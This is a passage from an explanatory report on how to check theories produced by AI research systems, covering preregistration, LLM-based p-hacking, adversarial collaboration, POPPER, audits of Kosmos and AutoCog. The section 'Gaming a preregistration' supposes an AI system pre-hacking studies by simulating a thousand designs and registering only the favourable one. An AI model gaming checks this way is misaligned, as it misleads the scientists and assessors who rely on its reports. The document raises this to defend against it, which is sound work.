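| Exclusions, including what to do with unreadable answers | The system drops the cases that disagree |
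| Sample size and stopping rule | The system keeps collecting data until the result is significant |
| The score and the rival theory | The system picks a comparison that it wins |
| The result that would count as failure | Any outcome becomes partial support |

If the theory is itself a trained network, the researcher has to freeze its weights.

The stopping rule matters more when data arrive quickly. A system that can recruit participants and collect their answers within an hour can check the results after every batch. If it makes ten evenly spaced checks and stops at the first significant result, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 19%.

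Failure needs a careful definition, because a non-significant result may just mean that the study was too small. The greenhouse owner could register the prediction that trays under a lamp will weigh at least 2 grams more than trays in the shade. The prediction fails if the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely below 2 grams, and succeeds if it lies entirely above. If the interval includes 2 grams, the result is inconclusive.

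Vaccaro would add details of the pilot work, such as how many prompts and which models the researcher tried. Plans can contain branches if the researcher writes the rule for choosing between them beforehand. For example, the owner might write that if most seeds in the first ten trays fail to sprout, the study will restart with a new batch of seeds.

Neither the AI system nor its developer should hold the only copy of the preregistered plan. If an agent can write to the folder that contains the plan, it can change the plan. A public registry such as OSF or AsPredicted can hold a dated copy that the agent cannot change, and the people running the study should keep evidence that data collection began after that date. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes keeping a separate record during the work of which choices AI shaped. This record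 could help readers see how the system came to propose this study rather than another.

Some researchers already freeze AI-generated work before testing it. AutoCog's developers preregistered a study of its theory of choice, and in some automated alignment research, method papers are frozen before the results exist.

### Three proposals from 2026

Three recent proposals would extend preregistration to different kinds of research involving AI. Vaccaro's covers experiments in which AI agents are the subjects. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) covers the use of language models as measuring instruments. Bisht and colleagues propose a registry for hypotheses that AI systems generate.

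Vaccaro shows how much freedom an experimenter has when the subjects are language models. Vaccaro tested nine models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The tests varied the prompt, the question, the size of the number and the handling of outliers, for 2,430 combinations in all. Some results showed a reversed effect, some showed no effect, and some showed an effect well above the usual human range. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

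Preregistration seems more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, because people can search through more versions. Vaccaro makes this argument in reply to some economists who have called preregistration pointless for such experiments. But preregistration doesn't stop someone from running the whole experiment on an existing model, seeing the result, and registering the plan afterwards. Asking for the pilot history exposes this only if the researcher is honest.

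Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose preregistering an analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher finalises the prompts and settings on current models, registers them with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the real analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. This is meant to prevent *p*-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result.

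They tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share was presumably zero. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day did about 50% of the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, and counted a combination as a successful hack if it pushed the estimated share at least three percentage points above the true share.

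| Task | Successful hacks | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |

They also preregistered their own experiment. Seven hacks worked on the last model before registration, and six of them failed on the first eligible model after it. During the period they studied, someone registering on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model.

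On the food diaries, about a quarter of all results crossed the threshold, so a combination picked at random would also have failed on the next model about three times in four. Tuning on one model therefore gave almost no advantage on the next, which is what the protocol should achieve. But a false result still had roughly a one-in-four chance of passing this lenient threshold. Only two of the food-diary results reached 59%, the level needed for statistical significance with 100 diaries. On the peer reviews, about one in eight of all results crossed the threshold, but 26% of the hacks carried over, so tuning kept some of its effect.

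The protocol can't remove a bias that successive models share. If earlier models all tend to mistake polished writing for AI writing, the next one probably will too.

Bisht and colleagues propose a central, machine-readable registry that AI research systems would have to use before running any simulation or automated laboratory test. Filing an entry would take one automatic request, which would remove most of the extra work that puts people off preregistration. The registry would also preserve failures that journals leave out, so an assessor could estimate what share of a system's hypotheses succeed instead of assuming one in twenty. The proposal's weakness is enforcement, because a developer could test hypotheses privately and register only the promising ones. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that agreement and compliance would be hard to get.

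### Gaming a preregistration

Maziarz agrees that preregistration makes *p*-hacking harder but argues it won't end the replication crisis, because it leaves scientists' incentives unchanged. Journals reward novel results, and results often depend on small design choices. A researcher who knows the field can choose a design likely to give a publishable result, register it, and follow it faithfully. A drug company, for instance, could enrol only the patients most likely to benefit. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking". If many teams do it, the literature fills with careful, preregistered studies that contradict each other.

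An AI research system could do this on a larger scale. It could simulate a thousand studies, find the one most likely to favour its theory, and register only that one. It could also register a thousand real studies and publicise the fifty or so that succeed by luck. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. These rules help against repeated registrations, but not against a single study picked through simulation to favour the theory.

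The best reply is that preregistration at least makes the choice of design visible. If the system registers a test of the watering theory in the greenhouse where the gardener starts at the door, a critic can read the plan and ask for a test in the other greenhouse. The owner can also let someone else choose the design, or follow Vaccaro's suggestion to register a range of designs with a rule for combining the results, and report all of them. None of this changes the incentives, so Maziarz may still be right about the literature as a whole. But someone deciding whether to rely on one theory can still insist on a hard test of it.

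### Scoring theories on papers published later

Running a new study for each of several thousand theories would cost far too much. Jansen and colleagues used a cheaper method to test the 2,856 theories that their system, Theorizer, generated using 13,744 papers. They gave Theorizer nothing published after June 2025, then scored its theories against papers from the following six months. The cut-off date serves the same purpose as preregistration, because the theories could not have been fitted to results that had not yet been published.

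Each theory covers a topic in AI research and contains one or more laws. For each law, a language model wrote about five predictions, specifying what experiment would test each one and what results would support or contradict it. A search tool then looked for relevant papers, and the model judged whether each paper supported the prediction, contradicted it or did neither. In all, the researchers checked 2,983 laws against 4,554 papers. A prediction's score is the number of papers that support it divided by the number that support or contradict it.

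| Goal given to the system | Source of the theories | Laws that at least one later paper tested | Average support where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Papers | 51% | 90% |
| Accuracy | The model's memory alone | 45% | 88% |
| Novelty | Papers | 16% | 61% |
| Novelty | The model's memory alone | 4% | 34% |

Reading papers helped a great deal when the goal was novelty, though the 34% is based on only 34 laws. It made little difference when the goal was accuracy, perhaps because many of those laws were already likely to be true. For example, a law that more training data improves translation would score well, but researchers would learn little from it. A researcher in the field could test this explanation by making simple guesses and having them scored the same way. If those guesses also reached 90%, Theorizer's score would be little evidence of the quality of its theories.

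Later papers can test only what other researchers chose to study. Even among the cautious laws, about half went untested, as did between 84% and 96% of the novel ones, which most need testing. The few novel laws that were tested may also be unusual, since other researchers found the same question worth asking.

Published results are also skewed towards successes, as Jansen and colleagues point out, so contradicting evidence is harder to find. This problem may be growing. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39 million papers and found that claims of no effect became much rarer after the release of ChatGPT. It also found that language models agree only weakly with scientists when judging research ideas. Models may be better at the narrower task of deciding whether a paper supports a prediction, but people should check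 a sample of their decisions.

Later papers may also share artifacts with the earlier ones. If researchers keep using the same benchmark, their results will keep supporting a law that describes a quirk of that benchmark. A preregistered study can avoid this by using a different benchmark, and it can test a law that nobody else has thought to study. Scoring theories on later papers is more useful for deciding which of several thousand deserve a preregistered study.

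## Setting rivals and outsiders to refute the theory

Whoever preregisters a study still chooses what to test, and may choose a test the theory will easily pass. In an adversarial collaboration, people who think the theory is wrong help choose the test. Supporters of rival theories look for an experiment for which their theories predict different results. They write down those predictions and which results would count against each theory, then give the experiment to a neutral party to run.

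In the greenhouse, a believer in the watering theory and a believer in the sunlight theory could agree to reverse the order of watering, so that the trays by the door get their water last. If the watering theory is right, the door trays should now grow heavier than the window trays. If the sunlight theory is right, the window trays should still be heavier. A neighbour with no stake in the answer would water and weigh the trays.

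Scientific disputes are rarely so easy to set up. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most had found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, largely because the two sides took so long to agree on methods. Serious conflicts and clear winners were both rare. Few scholars gave up their theory, but many qualified it. One team found that its own choice of analysis had caused part of the disagreement. These projects probably go less smoothly than the survey suggests, because nobody whose collaboration had collapsed replied.

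### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium ran one of the largest adversarial collaborations so far, testing two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and its proponents expect to find the relevant network mainly at the back of the brain. Researchers had mostly tested the two theories separately and had found evidence supporting each.

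Proponents of both theories and neutral researchers agreed on the experiments, the predictions and how to interpret each possible result. They published the plan as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). The protocol marks some negative results as less conclusive than others, because a limitation of the method could also produce them.

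*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*. The 256 participants watched for occasional targets among pictures of faces, objects, letters and made-up letters. Each picture stayed on screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and showed its subject from the front, left or right. The researchers used functional MRI on 120 people, magnetoencephalography (which records the brain's magnetic fields) on 102, and electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients. Neutral teams collected and analysed all the data. For functional MRI and magnetoencephalography, they tuned the analysis on a third of the data and reported results from the rest.

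| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex must carry this information | The back of the brain carries it, and adding the front doesn't help | Both areas revealed the category, but only the back clearly revealed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while a picture stays on screen? | A brief prefrontal burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the picture lasts | Lasting activity at 25 of 657 electrodes at the back, and the double burst at none of 655 prefrontal electrodes |
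| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | Those specialised areas and early visual areas, throughout | Neither pattern, on the preregistered measure |

The missing second burst is the strongest evidence against the workspace theory. Low sensitivity is unlikely to explain it, because the prefrontal cortex responded clearly when pictures appeared and the same analysis found double bursts at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain. The missing synchrony is the strongest evidence against integrated information theory, but it is weaker because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas. A second measure of connection between areas did show the brief link that the workspace theory predicts, but the researchers labelled that analysis exploratory, so it deserves less weight than a successful prediction on the agreed measure.

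Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. They acknowledged that a theory's proponents could respond by changing its claims about brain regions while keeping its mathematical core. Anil Seth, a consciousness researcher who took no part in the study, wrote in Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) that the predictions had never tested either theory's core claims, so neither theory could have won or lost outright. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that proponents of the workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data.

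Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?* called the result "effectively a draw" and described an open letter that labelled integrated information theory pseudoscience. The letter circulated a few months after the first results in 2023, and more than 100 researchers eventually signed it. Christof Koch, a co-author of the study who favours the theory, thinks the results prompted the letter, but Seth does not.

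Other researchers doubt that this method can settle the field's disputes. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out that there are more than two dozen theories, while each collaboration takes years and covers only a few. According to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another adversarial collaboration called INTREPID, some theories make no prediction about a given experiment until somebody adds extra assumptions, and their proponents then have little confidence in the prediction. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes INTREPID's plan to combine its results by Bayesian model comparison. This compares how probable each theory made the observed results, so a failed prediction counts less against a theory if its proponents had little confidence in that prediction.

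Some of these difficulties should be smaller for a theory that an AI system has written as a program. The program gives an exact prediction for every experiment it can take as input, so rivals can compute which experiments the two theories disagree on most. If the theory fails, its defender can still change the program, but everyone can see the change, and the new version needs a new test. But a defender may be harder to find, since nobody has spent a career on the theory. An AI agent could take that role, and AutoCog already uses rival agents in its search.

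### POPPER, an automated attempt at refutation

Agents can test a claim much faster than rival scientists can. Huang, Jin and colleagues built a system for this called POPPER (*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, 2025), after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses. One hypothesis they gave it was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling molecule of the immune system.

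A design agent first reads descriptions of the available datasets without seeing the data. It then proposes something measurable that should hold if the hypothesis is true, such as a correlation across tissues between the activity of ZAP70 and of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. It also states the null hypothesis, which in this example is that no such correlation exists. A language model checks that the test is relevant to the original hypothesis. An execution agent then writes and runs the analysis, which produces a *p*-value.

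POPPER converts each *p*-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that can be multiplied across tests:

*e* = κ*p*^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = ½, this becomes *e* = 1/(2√*p*), so a small *p*-value gives a large e-value. If the null hypothesis is true, every *p*-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the e-value averages exactly 1.

The product of the e-values works like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and stakes everything on each bet. When the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair, so the gambler has £1 on average however many bets there are. Because the average is £1, the chance of having £20 or more is at most 1 in 20, even if the gambler stops on reaching £20. POPPER therefore counts the hypothesis as supported once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted false-positive rate. If it runs out of tests first, the hypothesis remains unsupported.

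*Illustration, with invented numbers.* At α = 0.05, the product has to reach 20.

| Test | *p*-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 4 | 24 |

POPPER would stop after the fourth test. Unlike repeated checks of an ordinary *p*-value, stopping early this way doesn't raise the false-positive rate above 5%.

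In the ZAP70 run, α was 0.1, so the threshold was 10. The first test gave *p* = 1, the second gave 0.0088, the third could not be completed, and the fourth gave 0.00047. The final product was 30.78, which matches the formula if POPPER treated the incomplete test as *p* = 1.

This guarantee depends on three conditions:

- If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every individual test must be true as well.
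- Each e-value must average at most 1 under its null hypothesis, given everything the agents have already seen. They therefore have to choose a test before seeing its data, and their training must be independent of the data.
- The decision to stop may depend only on evidence already collected.

A natural test of the watering theory violates the first condition. The main null hypothesis is that watering time has no effect on weight, and the test checks whether the two are correlated in the owner's records. They are correlated, even though watering time has no effect. POPPER could therefore keep collecting large e-values for a false theory. The second condition is also hard to guarantee with public datasets, since the language model may have been trained on papers about them.

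Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields and on two sets of 20 hypotheses about which genes regulate an immune signal. To measure false positives, they shuffled columns of the data so that no real relationships remained. They set α at 0.1.

| | Six fields | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
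| True hypotheses supported (power) | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| False positives without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |

The false-positive rates are close to the intended 10%. The relevance check clearly matters, and so does the language model. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model than the one used for the main results, the false-positive rate on the interleukin-2 hypotheses was 78%. Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians who did the same task had error rates and power similar to POPPER's but took almost ten times as long. With so few participants, a real difference in error rates or power could have gone undetected.

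However, shuffling the columns removes artifacts along with real effects. In a shuffled greenhouse spreadsheet, watering time is no longer correlated with sunlight. The 10% figure therefore measures how often POPPER supports a false hypothesis by chance, and it may do so far more often when the data contain an artifact. Even without artifacts, one positive result is modest evidence. If one hypothesis in twenty is true, as in the earlier example, a hypothesis that POPPER supports has about a 25% chance of being true.

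POPPER also tests a hypothesis less severely than its name suggests, because it tries to refute the null hypothesis. With κ = ½, an e-value can never fall below 0.5, so even a badly failed prediction at most halves the product. Suppose the owner reversed the watering order and the trays watered last turned out much lighter. Karl Popper would count this heavily against the watering theory, but the system could make up the loss with one moderately significant result elsewhere. A tester can fix this by also using the theory's own prediction as a null hypothesis, for example that trays watered last will be at least 2 grams heavier. Large e-values in that test would count against the theory.

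### Audits of Kosmos

Outsiders can also check claims that an AI system has already published. Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research objective and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Every statement in its reports cites a paper or an analysis.

For *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), the developers took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to judge them without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The scientists ran their own analyses or literature searches.

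| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

A theory is usually a synthesis, so the overall accuracy figure is too high for judging whether to rely on one. The percentages imply that only 11 of 19 synthesis statements were accurate. With so few statements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The developers also chose the three reports, which they describe as representative.

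Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, independently audited Kosmos on three problems in radiation biology. They rebuilt each analysis and asked whether randomly chosen genes would have done as well. This is a harder test than asking whether a correlation differs from zero, because the expression of many genes rises and falls together. Earlier research found that most random sets of genes are significantly associated with survival in breast cancer.

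| Claim by Kosmos | Result | Random genes that did at least as well | Verdict of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA-repair genes before irradiation predicts how strongly cells activate genes controlled by the protein p53 | Correlation of −0.40 across 4 cell lines | 75.6% of sets of five | Refuted |
| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses one group of genes | Correlation of 0.23 across 16 cell lines | 34.1% | Not supported |
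| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | Correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines | 0.39% | Well supported |
| A score from 12 genes predicts when prostate cancer returns after treatment | Concordance of 0.613 in 248 patients | 1.7% by concordance, 37.4% by hazard ratio | Uncertain |

"Refuted" is too strong a verdict on the first claim. With only four cell lines, even a perfect correlation would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so this test could hardly have supported the claim at the usual 5% threshold. It would be fairer to say that Kosmos had no good evidence for the claim.

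The result for CDO1 is impressive if Kosmos picked the gene for biological reasons and then checked it. But 39 of the 10,000 random genes did at least as well, so if Kosmos searched through thousands of genes and reported one of the best, luck would produce a result like this. Nusrat and Nusrat's comparison can't rule out this selection effect because it uses the same dataset as Kosmos, a limitation they acknowledge. The log of the search might settle the question, and measurements on other breast cancer cell lines would.

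For the prostate score, concordance is the chance that, of two patients, the one whose cancer returns sooner has the higher score. Guessing would give 0.5. The hazard ratio measures how much the risk rises with each unit of the score, so it depends on how widely the scores vary. The auditors do not describe putting all the random scores on the same scale, and unless they did, concordance is the fairer comparison. They say in their abstract that the score captures no prognostic signal, but in their results section that it captures a genuine one. The concordance of 0.613 supports the second claim, although it is too weak to be much use to a doctor.

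### Confirmation in the laboratory

New measurements can expose a claim that only fit the old data by luck. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a study from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, published in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*. Researchers there, including Ross King, who built the early robot scientist Adam, combined language models and automated reasoning with a laboratory robot called Eve. They gave the system the genome of brewer's yeast, a description of its metabolism and the results of earlier studies. The system then identified questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the outcomes and revised its hypotheses.

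This is stronger evidence than a second analysis of the same spreadsheet. But it can't rule out an artifact of the yeast strain or the equipment at Chalmers, so another laboratory still needs to repeat the experiment.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search by Gary Peltz of Stanford University for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz chose two candidates, and the company's Co-Scientist agent chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration.

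We can learn little from comparing Peltz with the agent. If two of the five drugs work and both sides chose blindly, there is a 30% chance that the agent's three include both working drugs. The evidence for the two drugs doesn't depend on who suggested them, though it comes from cells, not patients.

Google DeepMind argues that validation is now the bottleneck in most of science. AI agents have made hypotheses easy to produce, but cells still take time to grow, and many scientists already struggle to get time in experimental facilities. Automated laboratories help in some fields, but they are expensive. The company recommends public investment in them and opening existing facilities to researchers with computational predictions to test. It develops and provides AI agents for research, so it has an interest in this advice. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical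 Discovery*, also describe laboratory tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. They note that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but call the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

When laboratory time is scarce, less demanding checks such as transfer tests and automated criticism can help decide which theories to test in the laboratory, even when they can't establish that a theory is true.

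### When a critic is independent

A critic that shares the proposer's model, data or literature may also share its mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each critic misses 30% of fatal flaws. If their misses are independent, five critics will all miss the same flaw only 0.24% of the time. Now suppose that 20% of flaws are invisible to every critic, because they all learned from the same literature, and that each critic independently misses one in eight of the remaining flaws. Each critic still misses 30% of flaws, but all five now miss the same flaw just over 20% of the time, and adding more critics who learned from that literature can't bring the rate below 20%.

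Evans and colleagues found evidence of several shared weaknesses. They gave 26 language models the background and central puzzle of recent preprints, asked for hypotheses, and sent some of these to the preprints' authors for rating. In all, 6,749 scientists took part. The researchers also trained a classifier to find null hypotheses (that there is no effect, relationship or difference). Scientists rarely proposed null hypotheses, and every model proposed them even less often. The researchers make the stronger claim in their abstract that no model proposes them spontaneously. Agents that could search the web also rarely proposed them.

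This matters because the right criticism of a theory is often that two things are unrelated. The study asked models for new hypotheses, however, and they may behave differently when asked to criticise one. POPPER's design agent states a null hypothesis for every test because its instructions require it. Evans and colleagues think models tend not to propose that things are unrelated because the published literature contains few failed experiments. If forty laboratories have tried an idea without success and published nothing, a critic that relies on the literature has no access to those failures, whatever its instructions.

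Three models rated these hypotheses, and none of their ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. All three tended to rate everything slightly above the middle of the scale. A smaller model did better after training on the scientists' ratings. When it compared two biology hypotheses, it agreed with the scientist 67% of the time about which was more likely to be true. Human peer reviewers don't agree much either. When one reviewer preferred one of two conference papers, another reviewer had the same preference 61% of the time.

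Switching to another company's model may not help much. Like Bisht and colleagues, Evans and colleagues found little sign that models from different companies differ more than models from the same one. But models that reason at length before answering produced more varied hypotheses than those that don't, so a mix of reasoning models may make a better panel of critics. Assessors can check this by giving the critics a mix of sound theories and theories with planted flaws, then counting how often the critics miss the same flaws. Fa and Culjak's falsification-first standard would need this check because it relies on reviewers' agents to attack a claim.

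Independent data matter more than an independent model for catching a dataset artifact. A critic, human or AI, with only the greenhouse spreadsheet might doubt the watering theory but could not confirm that sunlight was responsible. A visitor to the greenhouse could see that the gardener waters the plants by the window last.

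## One theory of human choice, from automated search to preregistered test

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues describe AutoCog, a closed-loop system for psychology, in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*. They ran it twice with human participants, and each run ended with a new theory of how people choose. Only the first run's theory went through a transfer test, and only the second run's theory went through a preregistered study.

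### The task and three older theories

Participants choose the better of two fictitious products. Several experts have rated both products, and the screen shows each expert's validity. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025), which reports an earlier automated search on the same task, defines validity as the probability that when an expert rates the two products differently, the one the expert approves is better.

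Suppose that four experts have validities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. The first approves only product A, the third and fourth approve only product B, and the second approves neither. Psychologists have three standard theories of what people do:

- Take-the-best follows the most reliable expert who rates the products differently, so it picks A.
- Tallying counts the experts on each side, so it picks B by two to one.
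- Weighted adding (WADD in the literature) adds up the validities, so it picks B by 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 to 0.9.

AutoCog started its first human run with take-the-best and weighted adding, and its second with take-the-best and tallying. One paragraph of the paper's methods section gives different pairs, but the rest of the paper and the supplement match these.

### One cycle of the loop

AutoCog holds two theories at a time, each written in words and as a short program. A cycle has four stages.

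In the design stage, each theory has an agent that argues for it, much as rivals do in an adversarial collaboration. The agent proposes an experiment that should favour its theory, and a statistic to measure the advantage. AutoCog simulates both theories and accepts the proposal if the statistic would distinguish them at *p* < 0.01 with 25 participants. If no proposal passes, AutoCog runs the last one anyway.

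AutoCog then puts both experiments online and recruits 25 people per experiment through Prolific, paying them $0.80 each. In the analysis stage, it simulates both theories on every experiment so far and compares the results with what people did. An arbiter agent decides which theory to revise or replace. In the revision stage, another agent writes at most ten candidates and keeps the one whose simulated statistics come closest to the human ones.

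Each theory in AutoCog comes with a range for every constant, and each simulated person gets values drawn from those ranges instead of values fitted to the data. The developers argue that this makes overfitting less likely, but a badly chosen range can make a good theory predict poorly.

The researchers supplied the task, the instructions, the limits on possible experiments, the form a program had to take and the two starting theories. One language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then filled every agent's role without further help. After the second run, the researchers chose which of its two final theories to pursue and designed the preregistered study.

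### Recovering planted strategies

For a known-answer test, the developers replaced the participants with simulated people who followed a planted strategy. They first planted each of the three standard theories, leaving that theory out of the starting pair. They then planted six stranger strategies. The error is the mean squared difference between the share of people choosing B under the planted strategy and the share under the recovered theory. Its square root is the typical difference between the two shares.

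| Planted strategy | Error | Typical miss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard theories, no added noise | 0.013 | 11 |
| Standard theories, half of answers replaced by coin flips | 0.011 | 10 |
| Standard theories, three-quarters replaced | 0.029 | 17 |
| Alternate between A and B | 0.003 | 5 |
| Repeat the previous answer | 0.005 | 7 |
| Answer at random | 0.014 | 12 |
| Take-the-worst (start with the least reliable expert) | 0.065 | 25 |
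| Use only the least reliable expert | 0.141 | 38 |
| Go against the majority of the three standard theories | 0.214 | 46 |

AutoCog's starting theories had an error of 0.066 on the standard strategies without noise, so the search clearly helped. The developers also report that the better of the two final theories had an error of only 0.0025 and call it indistinguishable from the truth, but they used the planted answer to pick the better one.

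A language model also rated how closely each recovered theory's decision rule matched the planted one, on a scale where 1 means the same rule and 0.5 a recognisable variant. The average rating was 0.70 without noise and 0.53 at the highest noise level. AutoCog therefore often found a variant of the planted rule rather than the rule itself.

AutoCog recovered the last two strategies in the table poorly. A theory that everybody chooses at random can never miss by more than 50 points, and AutoCog's theories typically missed by 38 and 46. The developers allowed 20 cycles instead of five for these strategies and describe the results as behaviourally aligned with the truth, which seems generous. They acknowledge that language models favour mechanisms common in their training text, but argue that the experiments correct for this. Judging by the table, the experiments seem to correct for it only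 partly. The strangeness of the strategies alone may not explain the poor recovery, though. In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski and colleagues planted four psychologically implausible rules, such as judging sequences with longer runs to be more random, and the system seemed to recover them better than the plausible ones. They suggest this is because the implausible rules were simpler.

When the simulated people answered at random, AutoCog correctly converged on theories equivalent to guessing, though the developers tried this only three times.

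The developers also tested whether the agents' choice of experiments mattered. With randomly generated experiments, AutoCog recovered take-the-best in all three runs, but never recovered take-the-worst or the strategy of repeating the previous answer. With the agents' experiments, it recovered take-the-worst in two of three runs and the repeating strategy in all three. This is good reason to think that the design stage is useful, although each result comes from only three runs.

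### Ten experiments with yes-or-no ratings

In the first human run, experts either approved a product or did not. Five cycles produced ten experiments with 250 participants in all. The winning theory gives each product the score

*S* = Σ *vᵢ*^γ *xᵢ*,

where *vᵢ* is an expert's validity, *xᵢ* is 1 for approval and 0 otherwise, and the exponent γ varies between people. At γ = 0 every expert counts equally, which is tallying. At γ = 1 the formula is weighted adding. A large γ lets the most reliable expert outvote the rest, as in take-the-best. So one constant turns three rival theories into special cases.

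The best theory's error across the ten experiments fell from 0.093 after the first cycle to 0.0097 after the fifth, which means the typical miss fell from 30 points to 10. The other final theory, in which people switch between take-the-best and weighted adding, had an error of 0.048. AutoCog had used all ten experiments in its search, so these figures mostly measure fit. The winning theory's figure is slightly stronger evidence than that, because the theory entered by the second cycle and stayed while later experiments added new people and new products.

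Two earlier projects had found similar formulas for this task. AutoCog's developers say those formulas became public well after their language model's training data ended, so they do not expect that the model learned them from that data. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it would be more so if the projects didn't share authors with AutoCog.

### Transfer to a study from 2014

The developers then scored the theory on data from Hilbig and Moshagen's *Generalized outcome-based strategy classification* (2014). AutoCog's experiments had used a task copied from that study, in which 79 people aged 18 to 27 each made 96 choices based on four experts with validities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%.

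| Theory | Error | Typical miss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCog's, with flexible weights | 0.038 | 19 |
| Weighted adding | 0.054 | 23 |
| Take-the-best | 0.076 | 28 |
| Tallying | 0.078 | 28 |

This tests transfer, because the people, the products and the research team all changed. The new theory did best, but its advantage over weighted adding is uncertain. The gap of 0.016 is about 1.3 times its standard error if the two errors are independent, and the paper reports no test of the gap.

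The theory's error was also four times as large as in AutoCog's own experiments, probably because it assumes too much noise in people's choices. AutoCog's simulated people guess on anything from 0% to 50% of their answers, which caps the predicted share for even the easiest pair at 87.5%. Hilbig and Moshagen's participants agreed with the statistically best answer 90% of the time, averaged over all pairs. The predicted and observed shares had a correlation of 0.96, so the theory ranked the pairs well but predicted choices that were too erratic. Something similar happened with choices13k, where online participants also looked noisier than students in a laboratory.

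A referee should also object to the baseline, weighted adding with raw validities. It gives an expert with a validity of 50% a weight of 0.5, although that expert is no better than a coin flip and a sensible person would ignore them. Hilbig and Moshagen point out that one has to subtract 0.5 from each validity to avoid irrational predictions. In the earlier example, this changes the scores from 0.9 against 1.3 to 0.4 against 0.3, and the prediction from B to A.

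The correction weights the four experts in the ratio 4:3:2:1. AutoCog's formula with γ = 3.4 gives nearly the same ratio, 4:2.7:1.7:1, so part of the apparent discovery about subjective weights may be people sensibly discounting unreliable experts. The resemblance is loose, because AutoCog's simulated people have exponents spread between 0 and 10. Still, corrected weighted adding is the baseline that AutoCog's theory needs to outperform, and the paper does not include it. In the original study, most of the 79 participants were best fitted by a version of corrected weighted adding in which choices become more consistent as the gap between products grows.

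### The theory of diminishing returns

The second run also had ten experiments, but experts now rated products with whole numbers, from 0 up to a maximum that the agents chose. The two final theories each had an average error of 0.018, compared with 0.138 for the starting pair. That pair was easy to beat, because neither take-the-best nor tallying uses the size of differences in ratings.

The theory that the developers selected holds that each extra point counts for less as the rating rises. It converts a rating *x* into a subjective value

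*u*(*x*) = (*x* + *s*)^α − *s*^α,

with α between 0.1 and 1 and *s* between 0.1 and 5. When α is below 1, the curve is steep at low ratings and flatter at high ones. A product's score *V* is the average of these values, weighted by the experts' validities. The probability of choosing A is

P(A) = (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−β(*V*_A − *V*_B))) + ε/2,

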